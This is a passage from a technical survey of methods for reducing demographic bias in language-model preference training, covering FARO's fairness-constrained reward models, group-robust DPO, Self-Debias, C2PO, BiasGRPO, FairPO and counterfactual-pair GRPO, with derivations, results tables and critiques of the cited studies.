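Under the bound, a KL divergence of 0.005 allows the gap to grow by up to 0.1. At 0.5 the added term reaches 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out, because a gap between two rates can't exceed 1. Divergence adds up over a response, so a 200-token response reaches 0.5 at an average of 0.0025 per token. Even picking the best of ten samples, as FARO's toxicity test does, can produce a divergence of log 10 − 0.9, or about 1.4.

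The bound can also fail for small groups, because the divergence is an average over all prompts. Suppose a model approves half the applicants in every group, and one group accounts for 1% of the prompts. Training raises that group's approval rate to 100% and changes nothing else, so the gap grows from 0 to 50 points. The average divergence is 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007, and the formula then limits the growth to at most 12 points.

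### Does fairness pass from reward to policy?

The most important theorem compares two language models, or policies, that start from the same π₀ and train with the same KL weight β. One uses a FARO reward and the other an ordinary reward from the same data:

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_ordinary) + ε

where ε is the optimisation error from the certificate. If this were true, a developer could work on the reward model alone and be sure of doing almost no harm to the fairness of the final model.

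The proof in the appendix starts from the known solution of the training objective, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). For a single prompt, raising one response's reward relative to another's makes that response relatively more likely. Choi and colleagues conclude from this that a smaller gap between groups in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the policy. That doesn't follow, because the policy also depends on π₀, which may itself be biased. The October draft says the theorem holds "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The 2026 version omits this phrase, but its proof still depends on the assumption, which is essentially the conclusion.

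A small example shows how the theorem can fail. A model decides whether to approve applicants from groups A and B. Human raters comparing "approve" with "refuse" choose "approve" 50% of the time for group A and 80% of the time for group B. An ordinary reward model learns a reward difference between the two responses of 0 for group A and log 4, or about 1.39, for group B. Its average p is 50% for group A and 68% for group B.

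Strict demographic parity requires these averages to be equal. Nothing can move group A's average from 50%, because its raters disagree with each other, so the constraint forces group B's down to 50% as well. The fair reward is therefore indifferent between approving and refusing anyone. With β = 1, the policies are:

| Model | Approves in group A | Approves in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
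| After training on the ordinary reward | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| After training on the fair reward | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The ordinary reward happens to correct the starting model's bias, while the fair reward preserves it. The theorem is more plausible when the starting model treats the groups alike, because the reward is then the only source of unfairness. The example also shows that demographic parity can prevent the reward model from learning what one group's raters clearly prefer when another group's raters disagree among themselves.

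Choi and colleagues also prove that FARO has a Pareto front between fairness and accuracy. But almost any method with a limited range of settings has one, including methods that work badly.

### Evidence from trained policies

Experiments show that a biased reward can produce a biased language model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people with male or female names. They made the preference data increasingly biased by flipping choices towards the stereotype, then trained reward models on it. They used each reward model to choose the best of several candidate responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen responses.

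With ordinary neural reward models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B gave stereotyped recommendations more often as more choices were flipped. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the training didn't include. Results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were similar.

A reward model that added up weighted scores on 89 written criteria passed much less bias to the language model. These criteria could show that an answer changed with the person's gender, but not which gender benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype except through other criteria that happened to correlate with it.

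These results support the idea behind FARO, that a developer can reduce bias in the language model by reducing it in the reward. However, Gaebler and colleagues reduced bias in the reward by restricting what the reward model could represent, not by constraining a gap between groups. They also chose from fixed sets of responses. With reinforcement learning, the language model can find new responses with high rewards, and some of these might get around the restriction.

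### FARO on BBQ

Choi and colleagues added an output layer that produces the reward to each of three small language models, then trained them as reward models on PRISM. They don't report which of PRISM's demographic attributes defined the groups. For each BBQ question, the reward model scored the three options, and the highest-scoring option counted as its answer. The shares of stereotyped answers below follow from the accuracy and the bias score, which the table gives on a scale of −100 to 100.

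| Model | Constraint | Ambiguous accuracy | Ambiguous bias score | Stereotyped share of wrong answers | Disambiguated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 63.9% | 14.73 | 70% | 83.2% |
| | Demographic parity | 63.2% | 6.81 | 59% | 83.9% |
| | Equalized odds | 63.7% | 12.96 | 68% | 82.7% |
| | Counterfactual | 62.9% | 10.55 | 64% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 42.1% | 11.91 | 60% | 71.9% |
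| | Demographic parity | 46.6% | 9.15 | 59% | 72.0% |
| | Equalized odds | 44.0% | 10.86 | 60% | 70.1% |
| | Counterfactual | 45.9% | 9.01 | 58% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 59.0% | 11.44 | 64% | 74.1% |
| | Demographic parity | 59.2% | 9.11 | 61% | 75.1% |
| | Equalized odds | 57.7% | 10.87 | 63% | 74.1% |
| | Counterfactual | 58.9% | 8.04 | 60% | 73.1% |

The demographic parity constraint more than halved Gemma's bias score. The score fell because the model's wrong answers became less stereotyped, not because it abstained more often, since accuracy on ambiguous questions hardly changed. This is a better result than in the tuning experiments where models mostly learned to answer "unknown".

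In the other eight results, the bias score fell by less, between 0.6 and 4.2 points. Equalized odds had the smallest effect on all three models. For Phi-3 with demographic parity, more frequent abstention accounts for about a third of the improvement. Choi and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smallest changes could be due to chance. Bias on disambiguated questions was within 1.5 points of zero in every row, which left little to improve.

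The comparison is seriously flawed because the rows without a constraint come from the original language models, not from reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint. Reward training alone or the switch from answering questions to scoring options might have changed the bias, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the fairness constraint.

Gemma's starting figures are also doubtful. Choi and colleagues say they used published scores, but Google's *Model Page* (2024) gives 83.2% for ambiguous questions and 69.3% for disambiguated ones, while their table gives 63.9% and 83.2%. Someone may have swapped the columns, although 63.9% would still be wrong. Ambiguous accuracy rose by less than a point if all four Gemma rows are swapped, but fell by 20 points if only the first is. More abstention can't explain the halved bias score in either case, but a 20-point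 fall would mean the model had become much worse at recognising when it lacked information.

The paper also reports how much each constraint reduced the gap it targeted. The largest reduction was 0.55, for Gemma with demographic parity, and the smallest was 0.05, for Qwen with equalized odds. If these are differences between probabilities, Gemma's gap started at 55 percentage points or more. That would be surprising, because Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM and found gaps of between 0.8 and 16.1 points in how often a model agreed with different groups. The figures may be proportions, in which case 0.55 means the gap shrank by 55%.

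### Toxicity, and what the tests leave out

The other test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention people with many identities. The original language model wrote ten responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The table shows how toxic the chosen responses were relative to ordinary ones, so 1 means no change.

| Model | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual |
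|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Choi and colleagues don't explain the column without a constraint. Some kind of selection must have produced ratios other than 1, so the column may come from an ordinary reward model. The effect was large for Gemma and small for the other two models. Equalized odds did best for Gemma here, although it did worst on BBQ. The two tests measure different things. Average toxicity doesn't compare groups, so responses could become less toxic overall while the remaining toxicity fell mostly on one group.

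Choosing among samples also leaves the language model as biased as before. The developer has to generate ten responses for every one that a user sees, and if all ten are biased, the reward model can't select an unbiased one.

Choi and colleagues do not report fine-tuning a language model on a FARO reward, so they never tested the transfer theorem directly. They plot Gemma's fairness and accuracy for different values of β, the KL weight in policy training. They don't say how they obtained the policies for this plot, but they may have reweighted the answer options with exp(r/β), which needs no training. The 2026 version calls the trade-off particularly robust for β between 0.03 and 0.1, while the October draft reported surprising sensitivity at values such as 0.05.

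A direct test would train two reward models on the same preferences, one with the constraint and one without, and then fine-tune the same language model with each. Gaebler and colleagues ran an experiment with this design, but without the constraint.

### A fixed penalty on the reward model

Li and colleagues tried a simpler method, a fixed penalty called FaRM. They asked a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would, then fine-tuned existing reward models to score the groups' answers equally. For two such answers a₁ and a₂, the loss is

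(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

θ and θ₀ are the reward model's new and original parameters. Unlike in most fairness penalties, a larger λ here means less fairness training, because it holds the model closer to the original.

The gap in agreement with PRISM's participants, averaged over nine attributes, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a Llama one. The average score on four tests of reward quality also fell, from 65.4 to 60.8 for Gemma and from 90.9 to 82.3 for Llama. Li and colleagues point out that with λ at zero, the best solution is a reward model that gives every answer the same score. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the reward models distinguish less between answers in general. They also picked the best λ using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are.

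FaRM and FARO used different models and tests, so their results don't show which method is better. FaRM's figures at least compare each reward model with its earlier version, but FARO's BBQ results include no such comparison.

### Extending the constraint to DPO and GRPO

For DPO, Choi and colleagues propose adding the constraint to the loss and replacing the reward with the one that the language model's own probabilities imply. The average for group i becomes

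qᵢ = average of σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)])

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every group's average is 50%. The model therefore satisfies the constraint at that point, however biased it is. The constraint can stop DPO from learning one group's preferences much better than another's, but it doesn't push the model to remove a bias it already has. Removing that bias would require a constraint on the model's answers, such as its approval rates.

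For KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked as good or bad, one proposal is to compare the average implied reward of good responses across groups.

The proposal for GRPO is less developed. Choi and colleagues describe GRPO as handling preferences group by group and suggest using the DPO formula within each group. But the groups in GRPO aren't demographic, and GRPO trains on a reward for each response, not on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO formula requires two responses, y₁ and y₂, so a developer would first have to decide how to form pairs, or constrain the average rewards directly. Choi and colleagues give no experiments for any of these extensions.

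## Preference training that favours the worst-served group or the less biased answer

Developers can make preference training fairer without setting a limit on the gap between groups. They can give more weight to examples the model handles badly, or train on pairs in which the preferred answer is less biased than the rejected one.

### Giving the worst-served group more weight

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all preference pairs, so a group that supplied 5% of the pairs has little influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

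min over π of [max over g of L_g(π)]

L_g is the average DPO loss on the pairs from group g. The worst-served group can change from one step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimise directly. Ramesh and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a weighted average:

max over g of L_g(π) = max over α of Σ α_g L_g(π)

The weights α_g can't be negative and must add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Training then alternates between the weights and the model. The weights change by

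α_g ← α_g × exp(η L_g) / Σ α_h exp(η L_h)

where η is a step size and the sum runs over all groups h. Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and η is 1:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Old weight × exp(loss) | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| New weight | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In the model's next update, the gradient from group B counts about 1.6 times as much as the gradient from group A. If each group's loss stayed the same, group B's weight would reach 92% after five updates. The weights stop changing once the losses are equal. In practice the algorithm draws one preference pair at a time and scales that pair's loss so that large groups don't get more influence from being drawn more often.

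The training procedure sets the group weights, as it does with a fairness constraint, but the developer doesn't choose a maximum gap. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex, as it is when a developer trains only the model's final layer. The proof doesn't cover LoRA.

They tested the method on Gemma 2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The prompt named the country, the preferred answer was the most popular one there, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. Over five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO in the worst-served country, and its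 losses were more even across countries.

The two worst-served countries appear to be Egypt and Japan, assuming the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions compared with China's 309, so giving small groups more weight would not have helped it. In simulations, weighting by group size performed nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but not when their preferences also differed. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance.

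Other papers extend or replace this weighting. *TPO* (2026) also guards against shifts in the prompts and in the preferences themselves. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes the advantage in GRPO rather than the examples' weights, so that each response's reward is compared only with those typical of its own preference group.

### Why equal loss doesn't mean unbiased text

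When the losses are equal, the model predicts each group's choices about equally well, but it can still favour stereotypes, as with FARO's constraint on the reward model. If most respondents in one country prefer a prejudiced answer, the model lowers that country's loss by favouring it too. Naming the country in the prompt makes this easier, because the model can learn a different answer for each country.

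Disagreement within a group causes another problem. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can get the group's DPO loss below log 2, or about 0.69. The algorithm keeps moving weight to that group even when its loss can't fall any further, and the other groups can get worse until their losses also reach 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by always treating the most popular answer as the preferred one, but then a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

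*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, points out that gains for the worst group depend on which group happens to be the worst and on how many groups the evaluator defines. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for every group and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 75% with five groups and about 72.5% with 20.

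### Sharing out the preference margin

Weights can also shift between individual pairs, which requires no group labels. DPO already does this to some extent. Its loss is −log σ(r), where r is the margin by which the model's implicit reward for the preferred answer exceeds that for the rejected one. The slope of this loss determines how hard training pushes the margin up:

push = σ(−r)

| Margin r | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
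|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The gradient shrinks on easy pairs because the model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Hard pairs produce larger gradients, but each one is only a small part of the average, so a few persistent stereotypes can remain after training.

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the margin as a resource that training should distribute evenly. The idea comes partly from *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which added a similar term to DPO and to reward models. Ouyang and colleagues state that their "fairness" means an even allocation of rewards across data, which differs from social bias.

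Self-Debias applies to models that reason before they answer. Each pair starts with the same reasoning steps and then continues in a fair or a biased way, and r is the margin between the two continuations. The fairness term uses Jain's index, a measure from network engineering:

J = (Σ rᵢ)² / (B × Σ rᵢ²)

B is the number of pairs in the batch. Margins of 1 and 3 give J = 16/20 = 0.8, and margins of 2 and 2 give 1. The preference part of the loss is

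−average of log σ(rᵢ) − λ log J

The experiments set λ to 0.1. At that value, the fairness term increases the push on the margin of 1 by about a fifth and reduces the push on the margin of 3 by about two fifths. The easy pair's margin therefore still grows, but more slowly than it would without the term.

The index also gives a perfect score of 1 when both margins are −2, even though the model then prefers the biased continuation in both pairs. At the start of preference training every margin is zero, so J is zero divided by zero, and the code presumably adds a small constant to avoid this. More importantly, J compares training pairs rather than demographic groups. If all the pairs concerned stereotypes about women, equal margins would not show how the model treats anyone else.

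Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA in three stages. They first taught it to answer fairly and to correct a biased draft, using 10,000 BBQ questions with fair reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then used preference training with the fairness term. In the last stage, the model produced its own preference pairs from 5,000 unlabelled questions, and they kept a corrected answer only if its last few revisions agreed.

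| Qwen3-8B | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| After supervised training | 96.8 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| After preference training with the fairness term | 97.1 | 67.8 | 80.8 |
| After two rounds on its own pairs | 97.0 | 71.2 | 81.7 |

Preference training added only 0.2 points to the average, and no experiment removes only Jain's index. The large gain came from supervised training, and about 85% of that gain came from two tests, one on credit decisions and one on school science. The results therefore give little reason to think that making the margins more even reduced bias.

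The evidence for the correction training is stronger. When the models were prompted to reconsider their answers, the original model's average score fell by 13.5 points, and that of a control model trained only to answer fairly fell by 34. The average score of the model that had also practised correcting biased drafts rose by 0.3. On 1,000 BBQ questions, the full method reduced errors from 89 to 26, and errors with stereotyped reasoning from about 26 to 6, although the model had trained on questions from the same benchmark.

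A second set of results, for Llama 3.1 8B, is doubtful because it appears to contain a copying error. Of the 32 scores reported for the trained Llama model without self-correction, 31 match Qwen's to the decimal, even though the two models' averages were 25 points apart before training.

### Preferring the less biased answer

A simpler approach changes the training data and keeps the loss unchanged. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote prompts, each with one biased and one unbiased answer, then used GPT-4 to expand the set to about 1,100. For the prompt "Describe qualities of a moral person", the preferred answer mentions honesty and compassion, and the rejected one mentions Christian values and going to church.

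Allam trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and got the best results with IPO. BBQ accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can provoke offensive text, fell from 0.17 to 0.11. On BOLD, which measures the toxicity of text about different groups, the score rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion, although Allam reports an improvement on every benchmark.

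### C2PO and its mined counterfactuals

*C2PO* (Feng, An et al., 2025) automated the production of biased answers. GPT-4o first wrote reasoning that led to the correct answer to a question, then rewrote it to reach a wrong answer through a specified shortcut, such as "Assume doctors are male". Each of the 15,388 resulting examples contains a question, sound reasoning and biased reasoning. The biased reasoning relies on social stereotypes or on unrelated shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because they share words.

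The biased versions change only the reasoning and keep the people in the question the same, so they aren't counterfactual pairs, although the paper calls them counterfactuals.

C2PO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and doesn't use a reference model. With m for the difference between the scores of the sound and biased reasoning, the loss is

−0.7 × log σ(m) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 − m)²

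The logarithmic term is the DPO loss with a different margin. Its gradient shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly, which might leave the stereotype only slightly less preferred. The squared term therefore continues to train the model on the pair until m reaches 1.

With the published settings, however, neither term is likely to fade. Since β is 0.1, m reaches 1 only when the tokens of the sound reasoning are on average e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as those of the biased reasoning. C2PO's margin grows slowly because it averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas DPO sums them. If training opens a gap of 0.5 in log-probability per token between two 200-token answers, DPO's margin grows by 0.1 × 100 = 10 and its push falls to 0.00005. C2PO's margin grows by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the push from the logarithm is still 0.49 before weighting.

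The table gives results on ambiguous BBQ questions. The bias figure is the sum of the gaps between each group's false-positive and false-negative rates and the overall rates. Unlike the usual BBQ score, it doesn't show whether errors follow stereotypes.

| Training | Llama 2 13B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, bias | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
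| DPO | 50.4% | 5.6 | 91.2% | 8.8 |
| CPO | 86.8% | 5.8 | 95.2% | 7.6 |
| Ouyang and colleagues' fairness term | 67.9% | 9.3 | 88.6% | 7.9 |
| Group-robust preference optimization | 51.9% | 7.6 | 97.8% | 3.4 |
| C2PO | 97.5% | 3.6 | 99.3% | 1.7 |

C2PO did best on both models. But CPO, a general-purpose method that also uses no reference model, achieved most of C2PO's accuracy gain over DPO on Llama 2 without any term aimed at bias. In a separate test, removing C2PO's squared term raised the bias figure from 7.0 to 8.1, so that term seems to help somewhat.

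Some of the training questions came from BBQ, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the test questions. The training did not include WinoBias, the pronoun test. C2PO scored 49.6% and 50.1% on it, about what guessing between two people would give, and the other methods did no better.

### BiasGRPO and its reward model

DPO learns only from existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers from the model being trained. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built a small reward model for bias by training RoBERTa, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, on 2,930 sentences from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence from sets of four, and a statistical procedure turned these choices into scores from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). On other text, the reward model's scores had a rank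 correlation of 0.47 with an established measure of attacks on identity, higher than that of any of the five existing scorers they tried.

They trained Phi-2 on about 21,000 prompts with three methods: DPO in its IPO form, GRPO with four responses per prompt, and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that compares each response with a prediction from a second network, the critic. DPO learned from pairs of answers written mostly by language models, while GRPO and PPO learned from the reward model.

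| Test | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved toxicity on BOLD with no loss of knowledge on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The BBQ result is much weaker. The trained model still named someone without evidence in more than two thirds of cases, and random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Increasing the responses per prompt to eight brought accuracy to 37.8%. The reward model had also been trained on BBQ sentences, which may have helped.

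Reddy and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to its comparison of several responses, which gives a steadier signal than PPO's critic. The number of responses mattered, since BBQ accuracy was only 27.8% with two per prompt. But GRPO with four responses generates four times as much text as PPO for each prompt, so the two methods don't get equal training from the same number of prompts. GRPO and DPO differ in both algorithm and training signal, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. An online version of DPO, which learns from the model's own responses, barely improved on the original model.

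The result held only partly for Llama 3.2 3B. GRPO again lowered toxicity the most, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, a larger drop than with DPO or PPO. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions like those in BBQ, only 999 of the 21,000.

A reward model that scores one answer at a time also misses biases that appear only across many answers. The sentence "The chess player is known for his strategic gameplay" is harmless on its own and scored 0.96 in the reward model's training data. But a model that wrote "his" for every chess player would receive the same high reward each time.

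### Balancing opinions in a summary

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses "fairness" in another sense. Its method, FairPO, trains a model to represent conflicting opinions evenly when it summarises a set of product reviews or tweets. The groups are, for example, positive, neutral and negative reviews, or left-wing, centrist and right-wing tweets.

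A separate model estimates how well a summary S covers each document d. The method subtracts the average over all documents, leaving c(d, S), which is positive for documents that the summary covers more than most. The unfairness of one summary is

(1/K) × Σ |average of c(d, S) over documents of kind k|

where K is the number of kinds. A second measure takes the averages over all the summaries before taking absolute values. If one summary favours positive reviews and the next favours negative ones to the same degree, both are unfair on the first measure, but they cancel out on the second.

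To create preference pairs, FairPO generates three summaries: one from all the documents, one after removing some documents of the most over-represented kind, and one after removing some of the most under-represented kind. It uses the fairest as the preferred answer and the least fair as the rejected one. During training, FairPO gives a preferred summary more weight if it favours a kind of opinion that recent summaries have under-represented.

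| Model | Unfairness per summary: original, DPO, FairPO | Unfairness across summaries: original, DPO, FairPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14, 4.72, 4.53 | 1.30, 0.94, 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12, 4.39, 4.04 | 1.57, 1.03, 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11, 4.46, 4.15 | 1.35, 0.62, 0.46 |

All three models used LoRA, and the figures are averages over three datasets. Unfairness across summaries fell by more than 60%, the clearest gain. Human raters compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 and DPO's fairer in 9. Li and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

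Equal coverage isn't always the right aim. The measure compares the average coverage of each kind of document, so a summary of seven good reviews and one bad one should cover the bad one as fully as a typical good one. But a shopper might reasonably want the summary to say that most buyers were satisfied.

### Labels and comparisons

| Method | Labels it needs | What training compares |
|---|---|---|
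| Group-robust preference optimization | The group behind each preference | Losses between groups |
| Self-Debias | A fair and a biased line of reasoning for each question | Margins between pairs, regardless of group |
| BiasDPO | A less and a more biased answer | Two answers to one prompt |
| C2PO | The correct answer, plus sound and biased reasoning | Two lines of reasoning for one question |
| BiasGRPO | Bias ratings to train the reward model | Several answers to one prompt |
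| FairPO | The opinion expressed in each source document | Coverage of opinions within one summary |

The methods that need no group labels are easier to apply, but they depend on a judgement, usually made by another language model, of which answer is biased. Group-robust preference optimization doesn't use such a judgement, so it has no way to separate prejudiced preferences from others.

None of the six compares a model's answers to people who differ only in demographic group. Suppose a model approves a man's loan application and politely refuses an identical one from a woman. Neither reply contains a stereotype, so a reward model that scores them separately could rate both highly. The training objective can penalise the difference only if it compares answers to paired prompts.

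## Reinforcement learning on paired prompts that differ only in race or gender

Demir, Shen and colleagues (October 2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model at Meta on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They used a reward model to encourage helpful answers and tested fairness terms that encouraged the model to treat both prompts in a pair alike. With the reward alone, the model became both more helpful and more biased. Adding a fairness term made bias increase more slowly, but none of the terms prevented the increase.

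### The pairs and the training runs

The prompts came from four public collections and were mostly health questions and ordinary requests to chatbots. A language model wrote two versions of each, either by changing a race or gender already in the prompt or by adding one. This produced 2,582 counterfactual pairs, of which 1,636 compare Black and white people and 946 compare women and men. A second language model labelled the pairs, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

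| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the group changes the right answer | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either match or differ | Advice before a blind date |

Another 725 prompts mention no group and served to track general helpfulness.

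Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person, so that it would begin reinforcement learning with as little bias as possible. They then trained five versions with GRPO on the invariant pairs, one with the reward model's score alone and four with different fairness terms. Each run had 1,000 updates and 16 responses per prompt. They ran each version four times, holding out a different quarter of the data for testing each time.

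The paper doesn't specify whether training changed all the weights or only an adapter. Full training is more likely, since the paper mentions no adapter or rank and its learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, would be low for LoRA. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a related study involving several of the same researchers, also describes "full-model" training of another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the same learning rate. The paper's results may therefore not carry over to LoRA.

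### Why GRPO can't see the gap

GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. So if responses to the prompt about a woman score an average of 4 points lower than responses to the prompt about a man, the training signal does not reflect that gap.

Comparing the raw rewards wouldn't show whether one person gets worse answers either. A reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 4 points to every score under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A 4-point gap between two prompts could therefore reflect worse answers, or only a different baseline for each prompt.

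Demir and colleagues tested how race and gender in a prompt affect the scores from their reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork. They took the starting model's responses that contained no racial or gendered words and scored each one under both prompts of its pair, so any difference in score could only come from the prompt.

| Score under the white or male prompt minus score under the other | All responses | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the Black or female prompt |
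|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same answer scored about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Answers also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. For race, answers written for the white prompt therefore scored about 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while answers written for the Black prompt scored about 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15 higher under the white prompt.

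The constant 0.24 has no effect on GRPO because it raises the score of every response to the white prompt equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The bonus for suiting the person in the prompt can affect training because some responses earn more of it than others. Suppose four answers to one prompt are equally good, but one is tailored to a woman and scores 5.3 while the rest score 5.0. The tailored answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6, so training makes tailoring more common.

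The test supports this explanation only indirectly, because it measured the average bonus rather than how much the bonus varies among responses to one prompt. It may also understate the problem, since it left out answers that explicitly mention the person's group.

Reward models sometimes favour women over men and Black people over white people. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of otherwise identical responses. A reward model trained on Reddit's legal advice forum scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time. Reward models trained on Reddit data also tended to score "I am black" above "I am white", while those trained on Anthropic's preference data tended to do the reverse. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training and similar ones after it, so the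 preference data is the likely source.

Kumar and colleagues made their reward models more robust by adding training examples with randomly chosen prefixes. A developer could first repair the reward model this way, or constrain it as Choi and colleagues propose. Demir and colleagues instead left the reward model unchanged and changed how training uses its scores.

### Four fairness terms

Here, x and x′ are the two prompts of a pair, y is a response to x, y′ is a response to x′, and r is the reward.

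Response matching compares the model's word choices directly. At each position in a response, it takes the next-token probabilities under both prompts, q and q′, after the same text so far. It adds their Jensen–Shannon divergence to the loss:

GRPO loss + λ × average of JS(q, q′)

The weight λ was 0.1. This term is the strictest of the four because it also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

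The other three terms compare rewards, so two answers can use different words as long as they score equally well. Reward symmetrization scores each response under both prompts and trains on the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here τ is a set of rules that swaps "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", or "black" and "white", so that the response fits the other prompt. Averaging the two rewards lowers the score of a response that does well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalise the gap itself. A response with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, and still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5.

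Reward expectation matching penalises the gap between the average rewards of the two prompts, μ and μ′:

½ (μ − μ′)²

The gradient of this term is (μ − μ′)(∇μ − ∇μ′), so a training step lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. GRPO needs a reward for each response, not for an average. The standard policy-gradient formula supplies it, because ∇μ is the average of r(x, y)∇log π(y | x), which weights each response by its own reward. Response i to prompt x then gets

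standardised reward − α(r̄ − r̄′)(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ and r̄′ are the average rewards of the sampled responses to each prompt and α is a fixed weight. For responses to x′ the correction is +α(r̄ − r̄′)(r′ᵢ − r̄′). In practice the averages leave out response i, so that a response can't distort its own correction.

Because GRPO's standardised reward is also proportional to rᵢ − r̄, this correction mostly weakens training on one prompt and strengthens it on the other. It doesn't change which responses to a prompt training favours unless the gap in average reward is very large. If the model tailors its answers to each group and earns the same average reward for both, the correction is zero.

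The transformed version solves this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt, so any difference in scale between prompts cancels:

½ (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²

The first part asks whether the answers written for a woman score better under the woman's prompt than the man's answers do once τ has rewritten them for a woman. The second part asks the same under the man's prompt. If d and d′ are these two gaps, response i to x gets

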